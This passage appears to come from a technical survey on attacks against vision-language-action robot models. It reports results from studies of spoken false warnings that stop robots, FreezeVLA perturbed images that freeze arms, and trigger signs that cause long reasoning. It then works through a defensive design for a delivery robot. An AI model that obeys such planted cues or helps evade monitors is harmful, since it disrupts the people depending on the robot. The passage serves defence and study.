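| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |

Different warnings worked better than repeating the same one, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence of the same emergency. The 98.3 percent is the attacker's best case. Averaged over all 15 phrases and every defence, a single phrase stopped the robot in 2 to 14 percent of tests, depending on the model and on how the speech reached it. The paper's introduction links the 98.3 percent to longer conversations, but the highest stop rate in the tests of longer conversations was 87.0 percent. The researchers inserted the words as text, so the test did not include a loudspeaker, a microphone or a physical robot.

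In this attack, the model reads a warning, concludes that it should stop and gives that command, without needing to reason for longer. A token limit would not help, because the harmful answer can be short. One defence, a required four-step check of each warning, might even add delay, because it led some models to write longer safety reasoning.

The other defences had a more serious drawback. When Steinberg and Gal told the models to treat all audio as unreliable, the average stop rate for the five most effective phrases fell from 67.6 to 11.7 percent, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL stopped less often, but in 88 percent of tests it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. When every kind of interruption is counted, the attack still disrupted it 98 percent of the time, 31.5 percentage points more than without an attack.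 These results suggest that the instruction to treat scene text as mere information is also risky, since a robot that follows it too broadly may ignore a real danger sign.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that froze robot arms with altered images. Most of the image attacks described earlier make the end signal less likely, but this one makes the model produce either that signal immediately or a token that means "do nothing". The output does not get longer, and the robot receives no movement command. The attacker needs the model's parameters but not the user's instruction. The attack program rewords a set of instructions until the altered image fails on them, adjusts the image until it works on those too, and repeats both steps.

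The attack succeeded in 76.2 percent of cases on average: 95.4 percent for OpenVLA, 73.3 for SpatialVLA and 59.8 for π0. All the tests used simulated tasks and digital changes of at most 4 steps out of 255. The attack lasts because a frozen arm's camera keeps the same view. Wang and colleagues add that people can mistake the frozen arm for one that is on standby or has finished its task.

A monitor that checks only for long answers would miss both attacks, so the robot also needs a check on progress, such as how long it has stood still with a clear path, or the share of its decisions that advance the task. Steinberg and Gal recommend, but did not test, keeping unverified speech away from the model that chooses actions, and using separate safety hardware or voice authentication. Physical emergency buttons and proximity sensors have the advantage that a recording cannot trigger them.

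### A delivery robot meets a trigger sign

This example combines these parts, using invented but plausible numbers. An indoor delivery robot drives at 0.5 m/s and has a planned path for the next 2 metres. As in the previous section, its model must decide within 2.5 seconds, using at most 45 tokens for reasoning and 15 for the command. A proximity sensor and a rule-based controller can stop the robot at any moment without the model.

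| Time | Model and monitor | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the camera takes an image that contains the sign | drives at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 s | the model starts to write | has covered 0.2 m |
| 1.2 s | after 32 tokens, the monitor raises an alarm | slows to 0.25 m/s on its planned path |
| 1.5 s | after 45 tokens, the software ends the reasoning and forces a command | continues slowly |
| 1.9 s | the software discards the command because of the alarm, takes a new image and masks the text in it | has covered 0.8 m |
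| 2.5 s | the model starts its second attempt | continues slowly |
| 3.3 s | the mask missed part of the sign, so the monitor raises a second alarm and the software gives up | brakes |
| 3.6 s | the software blocks further attempts at this spot | stands still after 1.2 m and sends the images to an operator |
| 45 s | the operator recognises the sign and confirms the route | follows the wall at 0.25 m/s under the rule-based controller |
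| 61 s | the sign is out of view, and the model starts again | continues slowly |
| 65 s | the model completes its third decision in a row on time and without an alarm | returns to 0.5 m/s |

In an example by Han and colleagues, a sign caused a 714-token answer. Without the limit, an answer of that length would have taken the robot more than 18 seconds. The robot would have reached the end of its path after four seconds and waited. It would then have photographed the same sign and started another long answer.

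Limiting the robot to one retry per place prevents this loop. After two failed decisions within a few metres, the robot may not use the model again until a person clears it or it has left the area. The software has to count failures by place and errand. If it counted them per image, every new image would reset the count, and the robot could keep retrying for as long as the sign stayed up. The count should also persist after a restart, because restarting is the first thing many people try with a stuck robot.

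The slower return to normal speed is the hysteresis from the Simplex design. If a single good decision were enough to restore normal speed, a robot at the edge of the sign's readable range could keep switching between the model and the simple controller.

The proximity sensor has to work throughout because a monitor that waits for the model's first words cannot protect a person who walks towards the robot from 2 metres away. At this speed, the robot has only 0.75 seconds to respond, and the first alarm comes after 1.2 seconds.

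The attacker has still delayed the robot by about a minute with one paper sign. If no operator is available, the robot could reverse to the last junction and take another corridor from its stored map, as long as its sensors cover the area behind it. A fleet can share the blocked location so that other robots avoid the sign, but then none of them can use the corridor until someone takes the sign down.

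False alarms would also sometimes stop the robot. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of decisions and its errors are independent, two false alarms in a row occur once in 10,000 decisions, or about every four hours. Errors on two images of the same difficult scene are unlikely to be independent, so the real rate would probably be higher. The developer should measure this rate on the robot's ordinary routes before deciding how many operators the fleet needs.
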